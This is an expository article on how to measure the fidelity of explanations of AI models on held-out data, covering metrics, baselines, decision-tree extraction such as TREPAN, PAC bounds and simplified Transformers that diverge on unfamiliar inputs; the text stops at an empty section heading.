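# Measuring the fidelity of explanations on held-out data

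## What it means to test an explanation on held-out data

Explainable AI is research on making the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. A modern model computes its output from a very large number of numerical parameters, and a loan officer or a doctor cannot tell from them why it refused an applicant or marked a scan as suspicious. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms humans can understand. The explained model is the model that an explanation is about.

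Explanations take several forms. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the explained model and is read in its place. For example, the TREPAN method extracts decision trees from neural networks. A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. A prototype is an example, or part of one, that represents a group of cases. Other explanations are plain sentences written by a person or a language model.

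Surrogates, attributions, prototypes and verbal explanations all imply something about what the explained model will do. A surrogate predicts the model's output for any input. If an attribution gives income the largest number, then removing income from the input should change the output more than removing a feature with a small number. A prototype implies that the model treats similar cases alike. A sentence such as "the model refuses applicants with heavy debts" lets a reader guess the next decision, and simulatability measures how well a person or another model can make such guesses with the explanation's help. Some tests use counterfactuals, inputs that differ from an original in a few respects, to see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Such tests are needed in practice to choose between explanations because, as Singh and Cyras point out in *Correct Explanations and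 How to Define Them*, many methods give similar yet diverging explanations of machine learning models.

The usual test borrows a routine from machine learning. Developers judge a model on examples that they kept out of its training, because a model can score well on its training examples by memorising them. For an explanation, the split runs between the cases that someone used to write or fit it and the held-out data, which served neither to produce the explanation nor to choose it. The tester runs the explained model on each held-out input, works out which output the explanation implies for the same input, and counts how often the two agree. That share is the explanation's fidelity. If f(x) is the model's output, g(x) the output that the explanation implies, and n the number of held-out cases:

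fidelity = (number of cases where g(x) = f(x)) / n

Exact agreement is too strict for numerical outputs, so testers average the squared differences, or compare them with the spread of the model's own outputs:

mean squared error = (1/n) Σ (f(x) − g(x))²

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − mean of f)²

Suppose a model gives three applicants repayment probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, while the explanation implies 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean squared error is 0.02/3, or about 0.007, and R² is 1 − 0.02/0.18, or about 0.89. The squared error is hard to judge alone because it is small whenever the model's outputs barely vary. An R² of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the explanation does no better than predicting the model's average output for everyone. On new data, R² can fall below zero.

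None of these scores uses the true answer, so test cases for an explanation are easy to get. A bank learns only years later who repaid a loan, but it can run any new application through its model today. Ideally, the test cases should be new to the model as well, because a model may behave differently on cases it was trained on.

### Fidelity and four properties it resembles

A bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. An analyst studies some of its decisions and writes a rule that the model refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income and approves everyone else. A new applicant with small debts applies, and the model approves the loan. The rule also predicts approval, so the case counts towards the rule's fidelity. If the applicant later defaults, the model's decision was wrong, which lowers its accuracy, or how often its output matches the true answer. The rule's fidelity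 doesn't change, because a good explanation has to reproduce the model's decisions, including the wrong ones.

For the same reason, comparing the model's accuracy with the explanation's cannot replace measuring fidelity. Nauta and colleagues object that this comparison does not show whether the two are wrong on the same cases. If the bank's model and the analyst's rule each classify 90 of 100 applicants correctly, but are wrong about different people, they agree on only 80.

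Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Faithfulness is the broader property that an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Loan officers would probably find a rule about debt plausible, because they would look at debt themselves. But suppose the model ignores debt and relies on postcodes, and heavy debts happen to cluster in certain postcodes. The rule then matches most of the model's decisions but gives the wrong reason for them. A refused applicant who pays off a debt because of the rule and reapplies from the same address will be refused again.

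An explanation is useful if people do a stated task better with it than without it. The rule failed the applicant, whose task was to get a loan, but it might still help a manager who only wants to forecast how many loans the bank will grant next month.

Fidelity is incomplete evidence of faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Anders and colleagues that, for any classifier, one can construct another that gives the same output on every data instance but has arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes the same point about surrogates in its online catalogue of metrics and lists a partial remedy. Testers can compute feature attributions for the surrogate and the explained model on the same inputs, then measure how much the top features overlap. Any flaws in the attributions will also affect this comparison.

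An explanation can also be correct about a model but look wrong to an expert. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi et al., 2025), a framework for medical devices by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlights the background would look absurd to a radiologist, but it would correctly show what the classifier uses.

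An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they rely on the model at the right moments and do better at their task, but the highlights reveal nothing about how the model decided. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility as separate dimensions that need separate evaluation.

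### Why the test cases must be new

Suppose the analyst wrote the debt rule after reading 50 of the model's decisions, adjusting the threshold until the rule agreed with 49 of them (98%). On 100 new applicants, the rule agrees with the model 82 times.

The drop should be expected. The analyst adjusted the rule to fit the 50 decisions, and had no way to tell which of them followed a general pattern and which fitted the 40% threshold by accident. In the extreme case, an explanation that simply listed the 50 applicants and their outcomes would score 100% on them but give no prediction for anyone else.

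The size of the gap depends on how many cases were used to make the explanation and how much freedom its maker had. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports a setting in which the gap nearly disappears. Each explanation is a simple linear formula for the model's behaviour around one input, fitted to 5,000 samples. Across 48 comparisons, the error on fresh samples differed from the error on the fitting samples by at most 0.005. We can't assume the gap would be this small for a free-form rule based on 50 loan files.

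Choosing between explanations uses up data in the same way. Suppose the analyst writes 20 rules, each of which would agree with the model on 80% of all applicants, and scores them on the same 100 held-out cases. Chance alone moves each score about four points up or down. If the rules err independently of one another, the best of the 20 will score around 87% on average, and the analyst will report a seven-point improvement that does not exist. Real candidates tend to resemble one another, which makes the effect smaller but does not remove it. The analyst can avoid the problem by using one set of data to write the rules, a second to choose the best one, and a third, untouched until the choice is final, to score it.

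Testing on new cases does not protect against every kind of overfitting. In *Unifying VXAI*, a DFKI review of evaluation metrics, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) warn that evaluation is circular when the method that produces an explanation already optimises the metric used to judge it. Surrogates are a common case. A surrogate trained to match a model's outputs will tend to match them on new data too, but the reasons it gives can still be wrong.

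### What a score of 82% is worth

A different sample of a hundred applicants would give a somewhat different score. The standard approximation for a 95% confidence interval around a share p from n cases is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 82 agreements in 100, this gives 0.82 ± 0.075, or roughly 74 to 90%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples and for shares near 0 or 1, gives about 73 to 88%. The calculation assumes that the cases are drawn independently from the applicants the score is meant to describe, so ten applications from the same household would provide less information than ten from separate households.

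The score also needs a baseline, which is the score one reaches without the explanation or with a trivial one. The bank's model approves 80% of applicants. Someone who has never seen the rule, and who answers "approve" every time, therefore agrees with the model 80% of the time. The rule gains two points out of the 20 that remained:

(82 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 0.1

The explanation closes a tenth of the gap between the trivial answer and perfect agreement. Researchers who test language models' explanations of their own answers make a similar correction for a baseline and call the result normalized simulatability gain. R² already includes such a correction, with the model's average output as the trivial answer.

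The interval of 74 to 90% includes the 80% baseline, so the test does not show that the rule does better than "always approve". Even 1,000 cases with the same 82% agreement would give an interval of about 79.6 to 84.4%, which still includes 80%.

When one outcome is much more common than the other, a single percentage can also hide how poorly a rule matches the model on the rarer one. Suppose the model refused 20 of the hundred applicants and approved 80. One rule might catch ten of the refusals and wrongly predict refusal for eight of the approved applicants. A second rule might catch only two refusals but get every approval right. Both agree with the model 82 times, but the first has a fidelity of 50% on refusals and 90% on approvals, while the second has 10% and 100%. A person who wants to understand refusals would much prefer the first. DFKI's catalogue lists fidelity per class as a measure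 for imbalanced data of this kind, and it seems the least a tester should report whenever always predicting the more common outcome would already score high.

A fidelity score depends on the cases used to measure it as well as on the explanation. Dasgupta and Frost (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, show that their measures of faithfulness depend on the distribution of the data at test time, and they derive bounds on the number of samples needed to estimate them. If the bank begins lending to students, the new files are out-of-distribution, meaning that they follow a different pattern from the data on which the bank trained the model, and the 82% is not guaranteed to hold for them. An average can also mislead within the original population. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* makes this point about explanations of single predictions, which can agree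 well with the model on average over a neighbourhood of inputs but be wrong in exactly the part that the explanation singles out. For example, the debt rule could match the model for nearly all salaried applicants but fail for most of the self-employed.

### What published guidance asks for

Advice on evaluating explanations is plentiful and scattered. Speith, in *A Review of Taxonomies of XAI Evaluation Methods*, counted nearly 250 proposed properties across 160 publications, and metrics that share a name often disagree. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. They found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked right, and one in five included a study with users.

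In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) rank evaluations by how close they are to real use. At the top level, domain experts do the actual task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and an important baseline is how much explanations written by people help. At the middle level, lay people do simplified tasks. One of these is forward simulation, in which a participant sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The lowest level, which they call functionally grounded, involves no people and relies on a formal proxy, such as a computed fidelity score. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the type of explanation, so in their view the bank's 82% would belong after such experiments.

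Jacovi and Goldberg focus instead on faithfulness, not help to users. They ask evaluators to state which property they are measuring, and to keep human judgements of quality, human-provided correct answers and users' task performance out of any test of faithfulness. They trace fidelity to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, disagreement counts against an explanation, but agreement is weaker support because the assumption easily fails, as the postcode model shows. They also expect no explanation to be faithful everywhere, and call for evaluators to report degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or regions of the input space instead of a yes or no.

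The review by Nauta and colleagues divides explanation quality into twelve properties, called the Co-12 properties. These include correctness, which is their term for faithfulness, and coherence, their term for plausibility, as well as completeness, compactness and continuity. They define fidelity much as above, either as the share of samples on which the model and the explanation make the same decision or as an average error, and they classify it under completeness. They stress that fidelity does not measure correctness, although other researchers sometimes present it as a measure of correctness.

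The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "explanation accuracy" for the principle that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the system's process. In NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) distinguish this from decision accuracy and relate it closely to work on fidelity. One method they describe treats the system's output as the ground truth and scores the explanation against it with an ordinary machine learning metric. They also report other researchers' warning that an explanation can mimic a model's predictions and still mislead its users.

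In DFKI's catalogue, the broadest of these efforts, Dembinsky and colleagues sorted metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, of which 18 address fidelity directly and three more in part. They use "fidelity" to mean reflecting the model's true reasoning, which is closer to faithfulness. Agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the model's is one of the 18 groups. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score. When there is none, they advise comparing the explanation with naive or random baselines, the kind of comparison that exposed the loan rule.

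The FDA researchers set no pass mark either and leave thresholds to each application. They recommend checking consistency first (whether similar inputs get similar explanations), then plausibility, fidelity, and finally usefulness, so that poor explanations are ruled out before an expensive study with clinicians. In that order, the heatmap that exposed the classifier's reliance on background information would fail on plausibility and might never be checked for fidelity, even though it is the explanation a hospital most needs to see.

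ISO/IEC (2025) published the first edition of the technical specification TS 6254 in September 2025. It describes approaches and methods for achieving the explainability objectives of different stakeholders, including academia, industry and policy makers. This descriptive scope does not by itself oblige anyone to test an explanation on independent data.

The older guidance also doesn't require that the test inputs played no part in producing the explanation. Neither Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels nor Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines include this condition. NIST's principle requires the explanation to reflect the system's process but doesn't specify a metric. Nauta and colleagues define fidelity as agreement on the same inputs, whatever their origin. They also describe a separate check that is closer to a held-out test, in which an explanation written for one input must also predict the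 model's output for a slightly different one. The catalogue entry on surrogates mentions unseen data once, for a method that compares outputs with those of the nearest training cases. An earlier survey, *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019), goes furthest by listing generalizability as a property of explanations separate from fidelity. But if fidelity only means agreement, the analyst at the bank could report the 98% without trying the rule on a new applicant.

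## Decision trees extracted from neural networks

Researchers who extracted decision trees from neural networks were testing their explanations on new cases in the mid-1990s, long before most guidance on doing so appeared. A decision tree applies a test at each internal node, such as whether a patient is over 60, and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the predicted class. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, which treats extracting a tree as an ordinary learning problem, except that the tree learns to predict the network's answers instead of the true classes.

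### How TREPAN builds a tree

TREPAN can submit any input to the network and get back a class. It first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's outputs. Each split divides these examples, so an ordinary tree learner has only a few left when it chooses its lowest splits. TREPAN therefore generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to the current node, and the network labels those too. It draws each feature's value independently from that feature's distribution in the training data. In the experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each split.

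The tree grows first where it has the most fidelity to gain. TREPAN scores each node n that it could expand:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that reach node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those inputs on which the tree already agrees with the network. Suppose 40% of inputs reach one leaf, where the tree agrees with the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it agrees 70% of the time. The scores are 0.02 and 0.03, so TREPAN expands the less visited leaf first.

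TREPAN's splits take the m-of-n form: an input passes if it meets at least m of n listed conditions. For example, 2-of-{a, not b, c} accepts any input that meets at least two of the three. An ordinary tree would need several nodes to express this. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one, as long as each addition improves how well the split separates the network's classes.

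TREPAN makes a node a leaf once it is very likely that the network assigns the same class to nearly all inputs reaching that node. The tree also stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes to keep the trees readable.

### Fidelity on four data sets

The four tasks were to diagnose heart disease (303 patients); to recognise promoters, the DNA sequences where the reading of a gene begins (468 examples); to recognise protein-coding DNA (20,000 examples); and to infer the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes. Craven and Shavlik used cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, or four for protein coding, trained a network and extracted a tree using all but one part, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. They measured accuracy and fidelity only on the test-set examples.

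For comparison, they trained ordinary trees on the true labels with two algorithms, C4.5 and ID2-of-3. The latter also uses m-of-n splits.

| Data set | TREPAN fidelity | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 90.9% |
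| Voting | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 87.8% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the ordinary ones on all four tasks, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. They were also small, with 9 to 12 internal nodes on average, whereas C4.5 used 155 on protein coding.

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, notes that held-out examples keep the fidelity estimate unbiased and come from the true distribution of the data, so common cases count for more than rare ones. This matters because the inputs TREPAN generates may not resemble real ones.

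Each percentage is an average over ten trees from ten networks (four for protein coding), so it describes the extraction procedure rather than any single tree. A hospital that extracts a tree from its own network would still have to measure that tree's fidelity.

### How fidelity limits the loss of accuracy

If the tree and the network give the same output for a case, they are both right or both wrong, and the case adds equally to their accuracies. Only cases on which they disagree can separate the two accuracies. Writing f for the network and g for the tree:

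|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ share of cases where f(x) ≠ g(x) = 1 − fidelity

In the heart-disease row, the accuracies differ by 84.5 − 81.8 = 2.7 points and the models disagree on 100 − 94.1 = 5.9% of patients, so the bound holds. With two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so only the network was right on (5.9 + 2.7)/2 = 4.3% of patients and only the tree on 1.6%. The accuracy gap is smaller than the disagreement because these two groups partly cancel out.

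By the same arithmetic, the promoter trees reproduce only about 40% of their networks' mistakes, compared with about 90% for heart disease. The trees disagree with the networks on 14.3% of cases. The networks err on 9.4% of all cases, and on about 5.7% of all cases the network is wrong and the tree is right. Someone who wants to know why a network misjudges certain promoters would usually find that the tree doesn't make the same mistake.

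The bound also applies to a baseline missing from the table, the agreement between a C4.5 tree and the network. A C4.5 tree is built without access to the network but will still agree with it on many cases. On heart disease, the tree's accuracy is 13.5 points lower than the network's, so the two can agree on at most 86.5% of patients, well below TREPAN's 94.1%. On promoters, protein coding and voting, the upper limits are 93.8%, 96.2% and 97.0%, all above TREPAN's fidelity. For those tasks, the published figures don't show whether TREPAN's trees match the network any better than C4.5's do.

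*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) looks for simple rules that reproduce the behaviour of large pretrained models for tabular data, and it corrects for chance agreement when scoring them. It requires a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8 between the rule and the model on held-out data, averaged over 49 data sets. Kappa is 1 when the rule and the model always agree, and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance, given how often each predicts each class. Of the two loan rules that each matched the bank's model on 82 of 100 applicants, the one that caught only two refusals would get a kappa of about 0.15, and the other about 0.42.

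For numerical outputs too, a surrogate can closely match a network but be less accurate. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate scored 0.92 for matching a network that predicts medical insurance costs, but it predicted the actual costs poorly.

### Model extraction with active sampling

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) also extract a decision tree, but they generate inputs differently from TREPAN. They fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training inputs, then, to split a node, sample directly from the part of the mixture that reaches it. The older "born-again" algorithm samples from the whole distribution and discards inputs that reach other nodes, which leaves few for the deeper nodes. Bastani and colleagues call their method active sampling and use it to prevent overfitting.

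Their main example was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many trees, which predicted diabetes risk from 384 features. With only 404 training patients, a tree learner can easily find splits that match the forest by accident. The researchers drew 1,000 new inputs for each split and scored the trees on 174 held-out patients with F1, taking the forest's outputs as the correct answers:

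F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of patients that both the forest and the tree classify as high risk, FP the number that only the tree does, and FN the number that only the forest does. The formula leaves out patients that both classify as low risk, so a tree cannot score well just by predicting "low risk" for everyone. At every tree size, the median score over 20 random splits of the data was higher than for the born-again algorithm or CART, a standard tree learner. Fidelity measures only how well the tree copies the forest, which had a low F1 of 0.24 against the patients' true outcomes.

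The extracted trees also had higher fidelity than CART trees on 12 further combinations of data set and model, though the margins varied widely. For a forest trained on prostate cancer data, the extracted tree had an F1 of 0.900 and the CART tree 0.818. For a forest trained on dermatology data, the scores were 0.970 and 0.967, a difference of about one case in a data set of 366.

A small difference in fidelity can lead to a large difference in performance. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), a shorter paper by the same researchers, extracted trees from a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The paper's tree chose the same action as the controller in 86.8% of test states, and the CART tree did so in 83.8%. When the trees controlled the cart, the paper's tree earned a reward of 190.0 and the CART tree 35.6, compared with the controller's 200.0. The bound on accuracy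 doesn't limit this loss of reward, because a wrong action changes the states that follow.

Craven found far less serious disagreements in a network that controls lifts. A tree with only four internal nodes matched the network's choice to stop or continue in 89.4% of states. Most mismatches occurred in states where the network rated the two actions almost equally. A fidelity of nearly 90% can therefore reflect serious or minor disagreements, depending on where they occur.

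The trees can also differ from one extraction to the next. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared the nodes in corresponding positions. With 2,000 samples per node, 52% of the nodes were identical between two trees on average, compared with 22% for the born-again algorithm. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%. Even then, about a third of the nodes depended on the random draw, so a reader shouldn't attach much meaning to any single split.

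Deliberately planting an error in a model gives more direct evidence that the extracted trees reflect what the model uses. Bastani and colleagues trained a forest to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and included the time to recurrence as an input, which reveals the answer. This feature appeared in all ten trees they extracted and was the top split in six.

### A test with 46 graduate students

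Bastani and colleagues tested whether 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning could read such trees. The students answered five questions about the diabetes forest using a 31-node tree (including leaves) and matching questions using a shorter list of if-then rules. One question was which patients a hospital should help to quit smoking to reduce diabetes risk.

The students were more accurate with the tree (p = 0.02). The rule list was harder to use because each rule applies only if the earlier ones do not. On a question about patients taking arthritis medication, 65% answered correctly with the list and 91% with the tree. In a similar comparison for the pole-balancing controller, the difference was not significant.

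An answer counted as correct if it followed from the tree or the list, whether or not it was true of the forest. For four of the questions, the researchers separately checked the answers against the forest. The tree's answers matched on all four and the rule list's on three. There was no group without an explanation, so the test shows that the tree was easier to read than the list but doesn't measure how useful either was.

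One branch of the tree looked implausible. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest predicted a lower risk for those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician who examined the tree suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on reducing their risk. The researchers confirmed that the pattern was present in both the data and the forest, so the branch described the model correctly.

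### How many samples a guarantee needs

Learning theory can guarantee a tree's fidelity before the tree is built, whereas a held-out test measures it afterwards. The guarantee is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). For a tolerated disagreement ε and a tolerated risk of failure δ, the theory gives a number of samples m large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the tree disagrees with the network on at most a share ε of inputs.

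Bastani and colleagues prove the weaker result that, with enough samples, their tree comes arbitrarily close to the tree their procedure would build from unlimited data. The theorem doesn't give the number of samples needed or bound how far that ideal tree may be from the explained model.

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, do give a number. For a tree chosen from |H| candidates that makes at most k errors on the m samples, they require m to be at least k/ε and

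m ≥ (1/ε) × [ln(|H| × (k + 1) × ε^(1−k) / δ) + k] + k

A tree that disagrees with the model on more than a share ε of inputs is unlikely to make only k errors in a large sample. But one of many candidate trees might do so by luck, so the required sample grows with |H|. For trees with three internal nodes and 22 yes-or-no features, Ozaki and colleagues set |H| at 3^22, or about 31 billion. With ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and k = 10, the formula gives 277 samples. This figure is cautious, since by a direct binomial calculation the chance that any of the 31 billion candidates passes by luck is at most about 3 in 100,000.

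The guarantee still allows disagreement on up to 20% of inputs. Suppose someone builds the tree first, then tests it on 277 fresh cases and finds ten disagreements. An exact binomial bound then puts the true disagreement rate below about 5.5%, with the same 90% confidence. The held-out test gives a tighter limit because the tree was fixed before the cases came in, so the bound doesn't have to allow for 31 billion candidate trees. The PAC formula is more useful for planning how many queries to make.

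Both limits apply only to the distribution that supplied the samples. Ozaki and colleagues' guarantee covers the distribution that generates their queries. Craven pointed out in 1996 that PAC guarantees do not hold for TREPAN's generated inputs, because they come from an estimate of the real distribution. In a task about diagnosing faults in telephone lines, many features depend on one another, but TREPAN drew their values separately and so produced misleading combinations. Its fidelity on real test cases was 89.3%, and it rose above 95% when Craven turned off the generated inputs. On heart disease and promoters, however, the generated inputs improved fidelity.

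Ozaki and colleagues applied their method to language models that fill in "she" or "he" in sentences about a person's birth period, location and occupation. The most frequent rule in the extracted trees linked nurses to "she". Ozaki and colleagues report errors on the training samples, not on held-out ones. However, the template allows only 360 different sentences, so one could compute the exact fidelity by comparing the trees with the models on all of them.

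For some models, a surrogate can match the model's output on every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, contrasts surrogates such as TREPAN's, which need to agree with the model only on a finite set of cases, with surrogates that are equivalent to it everywhere. It cites a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest or boosted tree ensemble can be compiled into a single tree with identical outputs. This result does not extend to neural networks, and deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard.

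### Size against fidelity

A larger surrogate can follow the model more closely but is harder to read. In the later experiments for the thesis, Craven raised TREPAN's limit to 31 internal nodes and the minimum sample per split to 10,000. Fidelity on promoters rose from 85.7% to 89.1%, but the average tree grew from about 24 conditions to 106. On heart disease, fidelity rose from 94.1% to 96.0% with only three or four more conditions. Craven suggests that the promoter networks give weight to many of the 57 features, which a small tree cannot express.

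A larger model doesn't always imitate a network more faithfully. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained two models to imitate a neural controller for a power grid: a decision tree with 100 leaves and a forest of 100 trees that had about 190,000 nodes in total. The single tree chose the controller's preferred action in 78.3% of test states and the forest in 63.3%. The single tree's action was among the controller's top three in 99.9% of states, so most of its mismatches were the controller's second or third choice. As the pole-balancing trees show, one would have to run the tree on the grid to find out whether these mismatches are harmless.

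Some extracted trees are too large to read in full. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) measures fidelity on 20,000 held-out decisions for trees with about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. An automated verifier can still take a tree of this size as input, but a person can learn little from it beyond which features it uses most often.

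The same trade-off between size and fidelity applies to surrogates made of formulas. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026), the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote surrogates for 32 models that predict outcomes after a stroke. It could only submit inputs and see the predictions. On patients who joined the trial later than those in the training data, its surrogates reached an average R² of 0.976 with a median of 128 terms, while an analyst's simpler formula reached 0.959 with 42 terms. In the same runs, GPT-6 Astra listed problems in the audited models, and 15% of the 1,089 reports that could be checked described something that was not in the model.

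## Simplified models that agree on the test set and diverge elsewhere

A held-out test cannot distinguish two explanations that make the same prediction for every case in it. Suppose a bank's model approves applicants in the upper of two income bands and refuses everyone else. In the town where the bank lends, everyone in the upper band lives in the northern postcode and everyone in the lower band lives in the southern one. An analyst concludes that the model approves northerners and refuses southerners. This explanation matches the model on all 1,000 held-out applications, so its fidelity is 100%.

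When a well-paid applicant moves south, the model approves the loan, but the explanation implies a refusal. When a poorly paid applicant moves north, the model refuses the loan and the explanation implies an approval. Fidelity is therefore zero among applicants whose income band differs from the one usually found in their postcode.

More test cases from the same town would not show whether the models diverge elsewhere. After 1,000 agreements and no disagreements, the 95% upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 0.3%, and 10,000 agreements would lower it to about 0.03%. Both limits hold only where income and postcode are correlated as they are in that town.

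Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give a formal version of this example. The model's output depends only on whether a feature x₂ is at least zero, and the explanation uses x₁ instead. Fidelity is perfect while the two features are perfectly correlated. If they become independent, and each is positive half the time, it drops to 50%. This matters to anyone who relies on the score, because a high-fidelity explanation can mislead its readers into trusting a model that they shouldn't, as Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found in *How do I fool you?*

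### Simplified Transformers on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, looked for such divergence in Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. Researchers often simplify a Transformer's internal values to interpret them, for example by plotting them in two dimensions. Friedman and colleagues put the simplified values back into the model, ran it, and compared its predictions with the original's.

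They simplified attention heads, the components that determine which earlier positions in a text influence the current one. A head computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for each position it can draw on, and gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query better. The first simplification used singular value decomposition (SVD) to keep only the few directions in which the keys and queries vary most. The second, clustering, replaced each vector with the centre of a group of similar vectors. Both used 1,000 training sequences to find the directions or groups. The third, one-hot attention, gave all the weight to the best-matching position, which required no data.

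The main task was to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. After "([]", for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is ")". The researchers trained small two-layer models on 200,000 sequences. They then tested the models on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training with other bracket types, on sequences with new patterns, and on more deeply nested ones.

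With only four of its 32 dimensions, the SVD version made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of the familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from it. On deeper nesting, the original's accuracy was about 75%, and an eight-dimensional version got some cases wrong at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. Anyone who used these simplified models to predict the original's behaviour would have underestimated how well it generalises. The simplified vectors still encoded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but they did not clearly distinguish exact depths, so the model often matched a bracket with the wrong partner.

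One-hot attention erred in the other direction. It closely matched the original model except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. This error is more dangerous for a developer, who would expect the original model to succeed in cases where it actually fails.

The test on familiar patterns was easier than an ordinary held-out test, because its sequences had at most 30 symbols and were much shorter than those in training. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh sequences from the training distribution, nearly all had new patterns, and the results were almost the same as for long sequences with new patterns. A random held-out sample would therefore have revealed the gap on new patterns, but not the divergence on deeper nesting.

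The second task was to predict the next character of computer code. The researchers trained four-layer models on Java functions, simplified one attention head at a time, and measured agreement between the simplified and original models on characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go (p ≤ 0.005), but there was no clear gap between new Java functions and more deeply nested ones.

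The gap was wider for predictions that require exact matching, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name used earlier. The most extreme case involved a head that appears to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. Reducing this head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in an unseen language.

Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes of the gap. First, the simplifications were fitted to familiar data, so adding unusual examples might narrow it. Second, a feature can vary little across the data and still be essential in rare cases, and a method that keeps only the largest variations will discard it. The models were small, and the experiments simplified a single component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps.

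### How many explanations can fit one model

Researchers can count the explanations that fit a network if the network is small enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a small network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Apart from some added noise, the network has only four possible inputs, so the test data cover all of them.

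The researchers searched for circuits, parts of the network that give the right output on their own, and found 85 that made no errors. They listed every way of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates, an average of 536 per circuit. This gave more than 45,000 explanations in all, most of them incompatible with one another. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median fell when one network had to learn several tasks at once, so networks with less spare capacity may have fewer possible explanations.

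Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. On this view, the postcode rule is good enough for a manager forecasting lending in the same town, but not for an applicant who is about to move.

Whole models can also agree on answers for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) asks when an open language model can explain a closed one, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. Across eleven models, agreement on predictions was substantially higher than agreement on which parts of the input mattered. The gap narrowed when the researchers took the correct answer into account, and it reversed on questions that both models answered correctly. Some of the agreement on predictions therefore arises because both models tend to find the right answer.

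### The proxy fidelity problem

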